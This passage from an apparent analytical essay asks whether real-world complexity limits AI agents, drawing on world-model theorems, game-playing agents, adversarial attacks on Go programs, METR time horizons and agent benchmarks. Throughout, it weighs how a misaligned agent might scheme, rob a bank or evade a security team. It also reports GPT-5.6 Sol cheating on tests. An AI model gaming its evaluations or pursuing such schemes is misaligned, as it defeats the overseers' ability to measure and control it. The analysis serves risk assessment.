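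A goal can take ten years and still have a depth of one, as "eventually own the company" does. The main theorem gives no useful bound at depth one, and the theorem about immediate goals does not cover distant ones, so neither shows that pursuing a single distant goal requires a world model. In the kind of world the paper assumes, an agent could even reach such a goal by wandering at random, because it has unlimited time and can always get from any state to any other. But real schemes have deadlines, and an agent can't keep trying if people catch and delete it.

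So the theorem shows that an agent needs a world model if it can handle a wide range of goals with several parts, including goals that depend on how often things happen. It does not show that every long plan needs one.

### Why both sides can cite the theorem

A defender of the argument from complexity can use the theorem to support premise 2, that long plans need an accurate model, at least when the planner is a general agent. Richens and colleagues make part of this argument when they write that the world's openness, complexity and unpredictability limit how accurately anyone can model it, and that training a broadly capable agent is at least as hard as learning such a model. In domains where nobody can learn a good model in advance, the agent has no guarantee of succeeding at long tasks. It would have to learn as it acted, no faster than the world responded.

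Her opponent can reply that the theorem doesn't support premise 3, that the world is too complex to model well enough. The theorem also means that developers don't have to write a world model or teach one explicitly, because an agent trained until it succeeds at enough different many-step goals will have learned one. When agents succeed at long and varied tasks, as some trained in simulated worlds do, their success is therefore evidence that they have learned a world model.

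Both sides accept that any generally competent agent has a world model. One side denies that agents will have good enough models and infers that they won't be competent, while the other expects competence and infers that they will have models, so the theorem can't show which side is right. It does count against anyone who expects simple rules to produce a *general* agent. Richens and colleagues accept that people often handle unfamiliar tasks with quick rules of thumb, and claim only that the ability to learn how the world works limits how far any such method can go.

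The theorem is also less relevant to chaos than it may appear. A model in the paper's sense contains only probabilities, so a perfect model of a roulette wheel is very easy to learn, even though nobody can predict a spin. The theorem therefore applies to risk in Knight's sense, where the odds can be known. The argument from complexity is mainly about uncertainty, where the odds can't be known, and the theorem's assumptions exclude nearly all of that.

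Richens and Tom Everitt showed earlier that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to such changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar environment. Suppose a warning light and an alarm in a building always come on together. An agent that stays in that building can do well knowing only that. In a building where somebody has unplugged the light, it also needs to know whether the light triggers the alarm. An agent that moves from its training environment to the real world will face many changes of this sort, so premise 2 may be somewhat stronger than the 2025 theorem alone suggests.

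### Hidden states and simpler questions

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. An agent that settles every either-or question by tossing a coin still gets at least half the best possible chance of success, but we can learn nothing from its choices. The extended theorem therefore requires a failure rate below ½. With *P* at 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and 50 tries, which the paper counts as 101 sub-goals, the bound on the error is about 0.12. An agent that randomises still needs a world model, though the model recovered from its choices is a little worse.

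He also shows that much simpler questions are enough. The onlooker could ask the robot to bet on either the door opening on the next push or the door staying shut for the next *s* pushes. If the door opens on 20 per cent of pushes, a perfect agent will bet on it staying shut when *s* is 7 (a 21 per cent chance) and on it opening when *s* is 8 (because the chance of eight failures is only 17 per cent). From those two answers, the onlooker can tell that *P* is between about 18.8 and 20.4 per cent.

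Cifuentes's other extension covers worlds in which the agent cannot see the true state. The result, which he calls "somewhat counterintuitive", holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. With unlimited time, the agent can carry out the task by moving at random, and it only has to get its bet at the start right. He says the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick. If the goals referred instead to what the agent observes, it could act optimally without knowing the underlying world.

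These caveats also partly apply to the original proof. Its questions are essentially bets on how often something will happen, so it is not very surprising that an agent that always bets well knows the odds. Richens and colleagues think many other sets of tasks would also work. This is plausible, but someone would have to show it for tasks such as running or breaking into a business.

*Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, by Goyal and Yadav, avoids some of the strangeness by requiring less. It shows that an agent which is optimal for a rich enough class of goals must encode a model of what it will *observe*, even if it can't see everything. The proof requires the world to return at least approximately to its starting point so that the questioner can probe the agent repeatedly, and developers can reset a simulated company this way but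 not a real one.

### Taxis with a strange map of Manhattan

Some language models perform well with what look like very poor world models, so they seem at first to be counterexamples. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained small language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models proposed a legal turn nearly 100 per cent of the time and usually found the shortest route. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from the models' routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The models' route planning broke down when the researchers forced detours.

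Vafa and colleagues explain why a high score for legal moves can mislead. Suppose Connect Four is played on a board 1,000 rows high until the board is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random uses no information about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions because columns are hardly ever full. Choosing a legal next move is an immediate goal, and an agent can often reach an immediate goal without a world model. Testing for a world model requires looking further ahead. One of their tests checks whether a program accepts the same onward routes after two different journeys to the same junction, as it should if it has tracked its location correctly.

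Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then looked inside the most accurate of the taxi models, which had learned from random routes through the city, and found a good map. For 99.6 per cent of junctions, they could tell with at least 90 per cent accuracy from the network's internal activity whether the taxi was there. They could also move the taxi's represented position near its destination, and the network would then choose a turn that led to the destination. The network had a kind of compass pointing towards the destination. When they disabled the compass, the taxi still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

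The network's mistakes came mostly from losing track of its position. It stores thousands of junctions in overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the true position weakens, the signal for a wrong junction can override it. The tests made this more likely by using routes unlike those in training. A typical test destination was 32 moves away, compared with 9 in training, and the network made an illegal move on 8.5 per cent of these rides. Forced detours raised this to about 26 per cent. Strengthening the signal for the true position made illegal moves much less likely.

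This is strong evidence that Vafa and colleagues were too quick to infer a bad map from bad routes, at least for this model. But it doesn't make the taxi any more reliable. The theorem shows only that a competent agent must have a world model. An agent can have a good model and still use it badly, so anyone who wants to predict what an agent can do has to test its behaviour as well as its knowledge.

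Arithmetic is a better example of success through heuristics. In 2024, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported that several language models add and subtract using a "bag of heuristics". Individual neurons respond to simple patterns in the numbers, such as a result falling within a certain range, and together they usually produce the right answer. For 47 + 36, one rule could place the answer in the eighties and another could give its last digit as 3. Combining them gives 83, though neither rule is a method for adding.

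A big enough bag of heuristics can therefore do much of what a model does, at least for problems like those in training. The theorem allows for this because it concerns only what someone could recover from an agent's choices. If an agent chooses well enough across enough goals, it contains a model in the paper's sense, even if that model consists of thousands of small rules and the agent never uses it to plan.

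Part of the dispute is about what "world model" means. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 400 works and finds that different fields use the term differently. It distinguishes between predicting one step ahead, simulating many steps, and revising the model when its predictions fail. The theorem is about one-step odds. An agent can in principle chain these together to look further ahead, but the taxi model shows how this might go wrong in practice. An agent with human opponents would also need to revise its model, because they would keep changing the odds.

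### What a specialist has to know

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) doubt that any real agent is as competent as the theorem requires. They prove that a suboptimal agent that chooses its actions from the current state alone will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some sufficiently deep goal. Small weaknesses compound over many sub-goals, as small risks of a dead end do in a long plan. The assumption of uniform competence can therefore hold only up to a limited depth.

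They propose looking at one transition at a time, meaning one result of taking a given action in a given state. Many tasks depend on a few bottlenecks, such as logging in to a website or submitting a payment form. If an agent does well on questions that isolate one of these transitions, it must have a good estimate of that transition's probability. For a transition with a probability of 0.5, a failure rate of 0.1 and a depth of 51, their bound on the error is about 0.04, compared with 0.11 from the original theorem. But the agent can be completely wrong about everything that its task doesn't involve. Their method also takes the true probability as an input, so a tester who doesn't already know that probability can't use it to check the agent's estimate.

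An agent with one aim may need to know very little about its world. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) proves that for a very broad class of rewards, an optimal policy reveals exactly *n* log *m* bits about a world with *n* states and *m* actions, to someone who starts out knowing nothing about that world. (Here *n* is not goal depth.) A policy lists one action for each state, so with 20 states and 5 actions there are 5²⁰ possible policies, and learning which one is optimal gives about 46 bits. A full description of that world takes 1,900 separate probabilities, so the policy reveals roughly one yes-or-no answer for every 41 probabilities. The agent may know more than its choices reveal, but it doesn't have to in order to choose perfectly.

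An agent that steals from one bank could be a specialist of this kind. It needs to know how that bank's login page and payment checks respond, and perhaps which scams the bank's customers will fall for, but it could be hopeless at running a shop or planning a war. The theorem gives no reason to expect such an agent to fail, and the agent's success would not be evidence that it understood much else.

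How long the agent can remain a specialist depends partly on how the bank responds. Wentworth's regulator needs a full model because it doesn't know which of many problems it will have to solve, and a security team can put the agent in the same position by changing the checks, freezing accounts or planting decoys. If the agent finishes the theft before anyone reacts, it faces only the task it trained for. But keeping the money for years while people try to recover it involves many different tasks, which makes the case for needing a broad model much stronger.

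## What agents learned in open-ended games and simulated worlds

The theorem on world models covers what a generally competent agent must know, but not how actual agents learned to succeed. Games are good for studying this because researchers can follow an agent from its first random moves and then test it in a game it has never played. Agents are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely.

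When such an agent does well, it may have learned general rules of thumb, or a model of the game that it may also use to plan. Results from games give some support to both replies to the argument from complexity, but people who understood the game wrote most of the simple rules that did well.

### Trying things out in XLand

In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) trained DeepMind's agents in a simulated world called XLand. XLand is open-ended, meaning it has an enormous variety of tasks and no single final objective. Each game takes place in a small 3D landscape of ramps and platforms, with coloured blocks and balls to carry and sometimes other players with their own goals. The agent receives a goal, such as holding a purple ball while standing near a yellow one, and tries to keep it satisfied for as much of the two-minute game as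 possible.

Software generated the games and kept only those that the agent had not mastered but could play better than an agent moving at random. When the researchers removed this filter, scores on the harder games fell by about 65 per cent.

The final agents earned some reward in every unseen test game that a person could solve. This is a weak test, because satisfying the goal for a single moment is enough. But they also averaged at least 65 per cent of the best possible score on games the researchers designed by hand, including capture the flag and hide and seek.

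In one test, the agent had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one but keep the black and yellow ones apart. A person would see that the purple cube has to go in the middle. The agent shuffled the cubes for most of a minute until they happened to end up in the right order, and then stopped. In another test, it had to reach a ledge with no ramp, a situation it had never faced in training. It threw objects around until a slab came to rest against the ledge, then froze the slab with a gadget and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues can't tell whether it was looking for a hidden ramp or just moving objects around because it didn't know what to do.

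"Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents" suggests that this kind of experimenting is a general fallback when the agent lacks understanding. The agents were also model-free, so XLand is good evidence that a general habit can work in unfamiliar situations. But experimenting carried no penalty in XLand, whereas someone who tries every door in a government building to find the records room will probably be stopped by a guard before finding it.

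DeepMind's next agent, AdA, also had to find out how each world worked. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) added rules to XLand, many of them hidden from the agent. For example, bringing a yellow ball near a black cube might make both vanish and a purple cube appear. AdA got several attempts at each task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world reset after each attempt, but AdA kept its memory of what had happened.

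AdA's score rose with more attempts on over 80 per cent of the unseen tasks. On 30 hand-designed tasks, it improved from one attempt to the next about as quickly as human players did, though lag may have held the humans back. It failed at a few things people could do, such as using one object to move another, which rarely comes up in XLand.

AdA's training included a small learned model, but it looked only four steps ahead, or about half a second, and predicted things like rewards, not what the world would look like. AdA didn't use this model to plan its moves during play. Yet it typically tried different combinations of objects at first, then went straight for the right ones in later attempts. In effect, it had learned a world model that lasted only a few minutes. An agent with a good memory can build a model by trying things out, so AdA's success doesn't clearly favour either reply.

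### Hand-written rules in NetHack

NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is much less forgiving. To win, a player has to descend about 50 levels, fetch an amulet and climb back out, which can take hundreds of thousands of moves. The dungeon is different every time, and a player who dies has to start over.

*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) reports on a competition that drew 631 submissions. Hand-written programs took the top three places. The best of them had a median score nearly three times that of the best entry in the neural network category, and even that entry used hand-written rules for everything except fighting. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports a more than fourfold gap between the two approaches, and that making trained networks bigger was not enough to close it.

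The winning program, AutoAscend, had three rules for dealing with hunger. It ate fresh, safe corpses until it was full. If it was hungry and there were none, it ate rations. If it was fainting, it prayed, but never within 500 turns of its last prayer. In a fight, it scored 34 possible actions and took the one with the highest score.

AutoAscend won with simple rules, but it also kept a record of the dungeon's layout, its monsters and its own possessions, and its programmers knew the game well. A newcomer would not know to pray when starving, or how long to wait before praying again. People who understood the game had written these rules beforehand, just as managers who understood their customers had chosen the cut-off for inactive ones.

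The rule-based program also played poorly. Its median score of 5,300 is just above beginner level, while people who win the game average about 7 million. No entry came close to winning. Some programs kept weak characters on the safer upper levels, which probably helps explain why so many characters starved.

An earlier hand-written program, BotHack, did better than AutoAscend and won the game. According to *LuckyMera* (2023), it won mostly through an exploit in an older version of the game, and that exploit no longer works.

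Language models still play NetHack poorly. In *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a library of 78 hand-written skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a monster. They scored progress as the share of human players reaching the same point who go on to win. Using skills instead of single keystrokes raised average progress from 0.7 to 2.0 per cent and cut the cost by 86 per cent. A small model trained first to imitate a larger one and then with reinforcement learning reached about 5 per cent.

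The hand-written skills handled routine play but did not cover every situation. When a guard in a vault demanded that OpenAI's GPT-5 drop its gold, no skill applied. After several useless attempts, the model drew on its broader knowledge, went back to single keystrokes and dropped the gold.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores on the same measure. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 20.6 per cent in the best of five leaderboard games. The older GPT-5.6 scored 25.7 per cent in its best first game, when it could use code to search a complete log of what it had seen and done.

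GPT-5.6 also played five games in a row. Its best score of the five averaged 24.5 per cent when it kept its log from game to game, and 13.5 per cent when it had no log. However, all five games started from the same random seed, so the agent could return to a dungeon where it had just died, knowing something about what was there.

### Learning a model in Minecraft

To get a diamond in Minecraft, a player has to gather wood, make tools, use them to dig for better materials, and make better tools. Experienced players take 20 minutes on average, or about 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

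The Dreamer agents learn a world model and then practise inside it. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch. The same settings worked on more than 150 tasks.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned without playing the game. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), it trained on a fixed set of recorded play, practised inside its own model of the game, and was then tested for an hour in each of a series of newly generated worlds. It reached diamonds, but only rarely. The researchers gave it its sub-tasks in a fixed order, so the long-range plan came from people. The Dreamer agents are strong evidence that a machine can learn a useful model of a complicated world, but much weaker evidence that it can then work out a long plan by itself.

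Google DeepMind built SIMA 2 on the Gemini language model (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, *SIMA 2*, 2025), so the agent enters an unfamiliar 3D game already knowing a good deal about what doors, axes and campfires are for. Gemini can also set it tasks and score its attempts, which lets it practise without a human teacher. It is hard to tell how much of its success comes from a model of the game rather than general knowledge, but its developers clearly didn't have to teach it each world from scratch.

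### Agents that write their own models and rules

The newest language models sometimes write down their world model, so researchers can read it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the aim. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 99.9 per cent when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7 per cent when it could keep only its notes. When it could keep its reasoning, it needed fewer actions than the typical person on 96 per cent of levels.

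Astra recorded where things were, how they interacted and which moves to make in which order. When it could also run code, it wrote small programs that modelled each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a route-finder, added rules for combat and then for moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. Fox and colleagues saw GPT-5.5 build a model of another maze without being told to, then search it for routes of more than 50 moves.

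These agents succeeded by learning a model and planning with it, after less experience than most people needed. This is strong evidence against the view that machines can't work out the rules of an unfamiliar world. However, ARC Prize points out that these games have fixed goals and no randomness, and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) asked AI agents to write programs that play the war game StarCraft II and the empire-building game Civilization. The finished programs had to play without consulting an AI model. Astra's three StarCraft programs won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games against the hardest built-in opponent, which cheats. Programs by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 won none. Astra's three Civilization programs won every game at the hardest setting the researchers tried.

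The agents had to experiment to find rules this good. On a simpler dungeon game, programs that agents wrote in one go won at most 27 per cent of games on average. Letting agents play the game while writing added 10 to 78 percentage points, depending on the model. In one Civilization session, new settlers kept dying. The agent blamed the enemy and twice built escorts, which didn't help. It then found in the game's log that the settlers were disbanding for lack of food and changed its building rule, but the finished program still won only 2 games out of 16.

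A program can win by following fixed rules that an agent found by studying how the world works. The agent may need a good model only while it writes the rules, and could then leave any number of copies of the program to follow them, each using little compute. The rules don't always work under new conditions, though. Under seven other settings, Astra's Civilization programs won 74 per cent of the games that reached a result, and they did worst when a second opponent joined.

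### Crude attacks on superhuman Go programs

In Go, players place stones on a board and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports training an attacker that beat KataGo in 97 per cent of games, although human amateurs can beat the attacker.

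The attacker lures KataGo into building a ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it. Looking further ahead helps, but KataGo still lost 72 per cent of games when it examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer.

KataGo's developer then had it practise from positions containing such rings. The original attacker almost stopped winning, but regained much of its success after further training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One was an arms race in which KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type. Newly trained attackers beat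 all three defences. In the table, each defended version faces an attacker trained against it.

| Version of KataGo | Positions examined per move | Games the attacker won (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 2022 | No search | 100 |
| Original, 2022 | 4,096 | 97 |
| Original, 2022 | 10 million | 72 |
| Practised on rings, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65 |
| Practised on rings, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56 |
| After the arms race | 512 | 81 |
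| After the arms race | 65,536 | 42 |

Most of the new attacks were variants of the same trick. People find the variants about equally easy to defend against and can explain the defence to a novice. KataGo seems to have learned to recognise particular rings without learning the general idea.

A defender can therefore be far more capable overall and still lose to a crude strategy. This should worry anyone who relies on strong AI systems to stop weak ones. But a misaligned AI that is cleverer than the people facing it may also have blind spots, which should give them some hope.

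But finding this crude strategy took about 14 per cent as much computing as KataGo's own training. The attacker practised against a frozen copy of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats. It could also query the copy's neural network to see what it would play in any position, and it used the answers to look ahead. So it had an excellent model of one opponent but very little understanding of Go, much like the agent that knows a single bank's login page. Without that practice, the trick was hard to find. KataGo had been public for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of its many users had exploited this weakness.

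Once the trick was known, people could learn it and use it themselves. A Go expert on the team learned it from the attacker's games and then won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer. The trained attacker won only 6.1 per cent of its games against another program, Leela Zero, and 3.5 per cent against a third, ELF OpenGo, but people who understood the trick have used it to beat both.

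### What simulations leave out

Nearly all these agents could fail any number of times. AdA trained for 100 billion steps, or more than a century of play, in a world that reset after every attempt. A person planning a fraud can't get that much practice on the same bank.

The rules of the games also stayed the same while the agent learned them. AdA's first attempt at a task helped with its second only because the hidden rules hadn't changed in between. BotHack and the Go attacker are exceptions, because people noticed their exploits and changed the game or the opponent. BotHack's exploit stopped working, and the Go attacker needed a lot more training to recover. Schemes in the real world would face this kind of response much more often.

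These objections are weaker when the target is software. An attacker with a copy of the victim's program can practise on it, restarting it after every failure, without the victim seeing the failed attempts. Wang and colleagues suggest that someone could learn an attack on an open program this way and then use it on a closed one. Nobody can make a practice copy of an electorate or a board of directors, so results from games are a better guide to attacks on computers than to schemes that depend on how people will react.

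Agents can also learn without damaging failures by using recordings, as Dreamer 4 did, but only where recordings of similar situations exist. There are many recordings of Minecraft and of a good deal of office work, but very few of anyone seizing power. For office work, tests on paid jobs can show more directly how well agents cope.

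## How much the messiness of real work holds back AI agents

Ordinary work often lacks the fixed rules and clear score of a game. Clients change their minds, some instructions are never written down, and a sent email can't be taken back. If complexity protects people from AI agents, the agents should keep failing at ordinary work even as they master tidy problems. Agents fail more often at messy tasks than at tidy ones of the same length, but they have been improving quickly at messy tasks. The best evidence of a lasting problem comes from agents doing research, where they have to judge what is worth doing.

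### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

The best-known measure comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) assembled about 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out a certain type of file, took a person a few seconds, and many of the longest took eight hours or more. The team timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, then ran each AI model about eight times on each task.

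A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. It does not measure how long the model can work alone, and agents usually finish much faster than people. The researchers find the horizon by fitting a curve to the results:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the horizon (the value of *t* at which *p* is one half), and *β* controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

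A model with a horizon of 110 minutes fails half of its attempts at tasks of that length. A scheme that a single alarm can end needs a success rate closer to 99 per cent than to 50. Requiring 80 per cent success made the horizons four to six times shorter. If the factor is five, *β* is ln 4/ln 5, or about 0.86, and the same curve makes the 99 per cent horizon about 200 times shorter than the 50 per cent one. A model with a 16-hour horizon would then be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of less than five minutes. This is an extrapolation, and METR (2026) warns that measuring a 99 per cent horizon would take about 300 very different tasks of each length, with almost no scoring errors.

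The 50 per cent success rate is also an average over very different tasks. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for example, GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that can choose its targets may therefore do much better than its horizon suggests, because it can stick to the kinds of job it always gets right.

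### Sixteen kinds of mess

Kwa and colleagues also scored each of their longer tasks for messiness, giving it one point for each of 16 features it had. The features included mistakes the agent can't undo, an environment that changes while it works, opponents that exploit its weaknesses, and no way to check an answer before submitting it.

Each extra point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, compared with what the task's length alone would predict. The average task scored 3.2, and none scored above 8. The researchers estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. If the trend stayed linear beyond the tasks tested, a task that scored 9 would have a success rate 47 points lower than an average task of the same length, enough to reduce a 50% chance of success to about 3%. However, the researchers chose the 16 features in the score partly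 because they had seen models struggle with them, so the trend probably overstates the effect of messiness in general.

Agents improved just as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones. Between January 2023 and May 2025, their success rate on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier half and the tidier half. This is evidence that messiness isn't a barrier to progress, but it isn't very strong, because even the messier half was fairly tidy. No task required the agent to cooperate or compete with people or other agents, and people's reactions should be the biggest obstacle to an agent plotting harm.

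Messiness that slows people down may not hinder an AI agent. In one task, the agent had to find a fact in a set of folders. When the researchers gave the folders random numbers for names and the files meaningless names, the time people needed rose from 24 minutes to 53, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 model rose from 34 to 50 per cent. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", so o1 often searched for that phrase, found nothing because the file used a slightly different name, and guessed. The messier version left out this hint, so o1 searched more widely.

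Agents failed at other tasks because they didn't know the local situation. METR tested them on repairs to its own software, which the programmers who maintained it could do 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors. One repair, adding simple comments to ten files, took the maintainers less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half. AI models failed at it all 30 times. They knew the programming tools well, but not how the project fitted together. Hidden facts like these are a real obstacle and part of what makes the world complex, but they have little to do with unpredictability. An agent could learn them by reading the project's files and history, as a new employee does.

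### What METR's figures look like in 2026

By 2026, the best models had nearly outgrown METR's tasks.

| Model | When METR reported it | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours |

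Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Opus 4.6's time horizon could plausibly be anywhere from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January she had guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought her forecasts for software had been much too conservative.

The range for GPT-5.6 Sol is even wider because the model often cheated. METR's estimate was 11.3 hours when it counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted it as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). METR had already increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder, and METR regards any figure above 16 hours as unreliable.

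People outside METR have also checked its statistics. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons were much less certain, since a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

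METR acknowledges that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, that the people it times have little background knowledge of the job, and that time horizons in other fields may differ by several orders of magnitude. Agents also do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically. The trend is therefore good evidence of rapid progress on well-defined software tasks, but a poor guide to how long an agent could run a company or carry out a conspiracy.

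### Freelance jobs

Paid work is a better test of whether this progress carries over. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on real paid projects that freelancers had already completed, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. The freelancers had spent about 29 hours on each project on average. People then judged whether a reasonable client would find each agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

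In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a score of 41.3 per cent for that model at high effort, and scores between 17.9 and 21.3 per cent for three others. Fable 5.2 still fails on about three projects in five, and a freelancer with that failure rate would soon lose their clients. But the rise within about a year shows that the 2.5 per cent score was not proof that real work was too messy for AI.

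The index has only some of the messiness of real work. It has no automatic score, and the agent has to work out what a good result would look like. But somebody else has already found the client, agreed on what she wants and collected the files. A bad draft has no consequences for the agent, and no rival is trying to spoil the work.

### Running a shop

When a business runs for months, early mistakes affect what happens later. In February 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a small daily fee. These tasks are simple, and the better models made a profit in most runs. But every model had some runs that failed because the agent misread a delivery date, forgot an order or went off on a tangent from which it rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly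 decided that the business had closed, then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

Andon Labs doubted that memory limits caused these breakdowns, because they did not cluster around the point where the agent's working memory filled up. The FBI episode looks more like a failure to understand the situation. The agent had one false belief and interpreted everything that followed in light of it, so more persistence would have made the problem worse.

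Andon Labs and Anthropic also let Claude run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss, let staff talk it into discounts and told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It did much better in a second trial later that year, with newer models and better tools. Anthropic said one of the most helpful changes was making it follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before giving a quote. A simple rule like this can partly substitute for understanding, but people wrote it after watching the first shop lose money.

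METR's records also suggest that persistence alone does not explain the progress. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and found that 12 failed because the model kept repeating an action that had not worked. The later o1 model did this in only 2 of 32 failures. The older model was in a sense more persistent, and the improvement came from detecting failures and trying something else, which takes at least a rough diagnosis of what went wrong. But o1 gave up too early in half of its failures, so more persistence would have helped it.

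### Driverless cars and rare events

Driving is probably the messiest job that AI does on a large scale, because the road is full of people who react to the car. In November 2026, *Fortune* reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found that its cars were involved in 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence that a machine can act well in the open world without predicting it exactly. Like the outfielder, a car can keep looking and correcting its course, and it can usually slow down or stop if it is unsure.

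Yet that same month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways because several had driven into a construction closure. One had tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

A low average crash rate is weak evidence that a car handles rare situations well, because they make up so few of the miles. Suppose a situation comes up once in 10 million miles. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year would take more than 800 years, on average, to meet it, while Waymo's fleet would have met it about 27 times. Waymo can learn from all 27 and update every car, but until it does, every car with the same software is likely to make the same mistake. That may be why *several* cars entered the closure. Human drivers vary, so they are less likely to all make the same mistake.

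A misaligned agent could show the same pattern, doing everyday tasks very well but blundering when something unusual happened, and its opponents could create unusual situations on purpose. Waymo also shows that people respond to a strange mistake by taking away permission to operate, even when nobody gets hurt. A taxi company can fix its software and ask for permission again, but this would be much harder for an agent that people had caught scheming.

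### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor and colleagues call the gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks a "growing chasm". This is plausible, since it is much easier to reward an agent for code that passes its tests than for a promising research idea whose value may take years to confirm.

METR's November 2026 update gives them some support. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update included much longer and more open-ended tasks. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

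These results show that a gap exists, but we need at least two measurements to show that it is growing. Kapoor and colleagues have so far reported only their first results on agents' research papers, and they plan to repeat the exercise with better models. Where researchers have repeated measurements, the evidence is mostly against a growing gap. Agents improved about as fast on the messier half of METR's 2025 tasks as on the tidier half, and scores on the Remote Labor Index rose sixteenfold even though people judge all the work.

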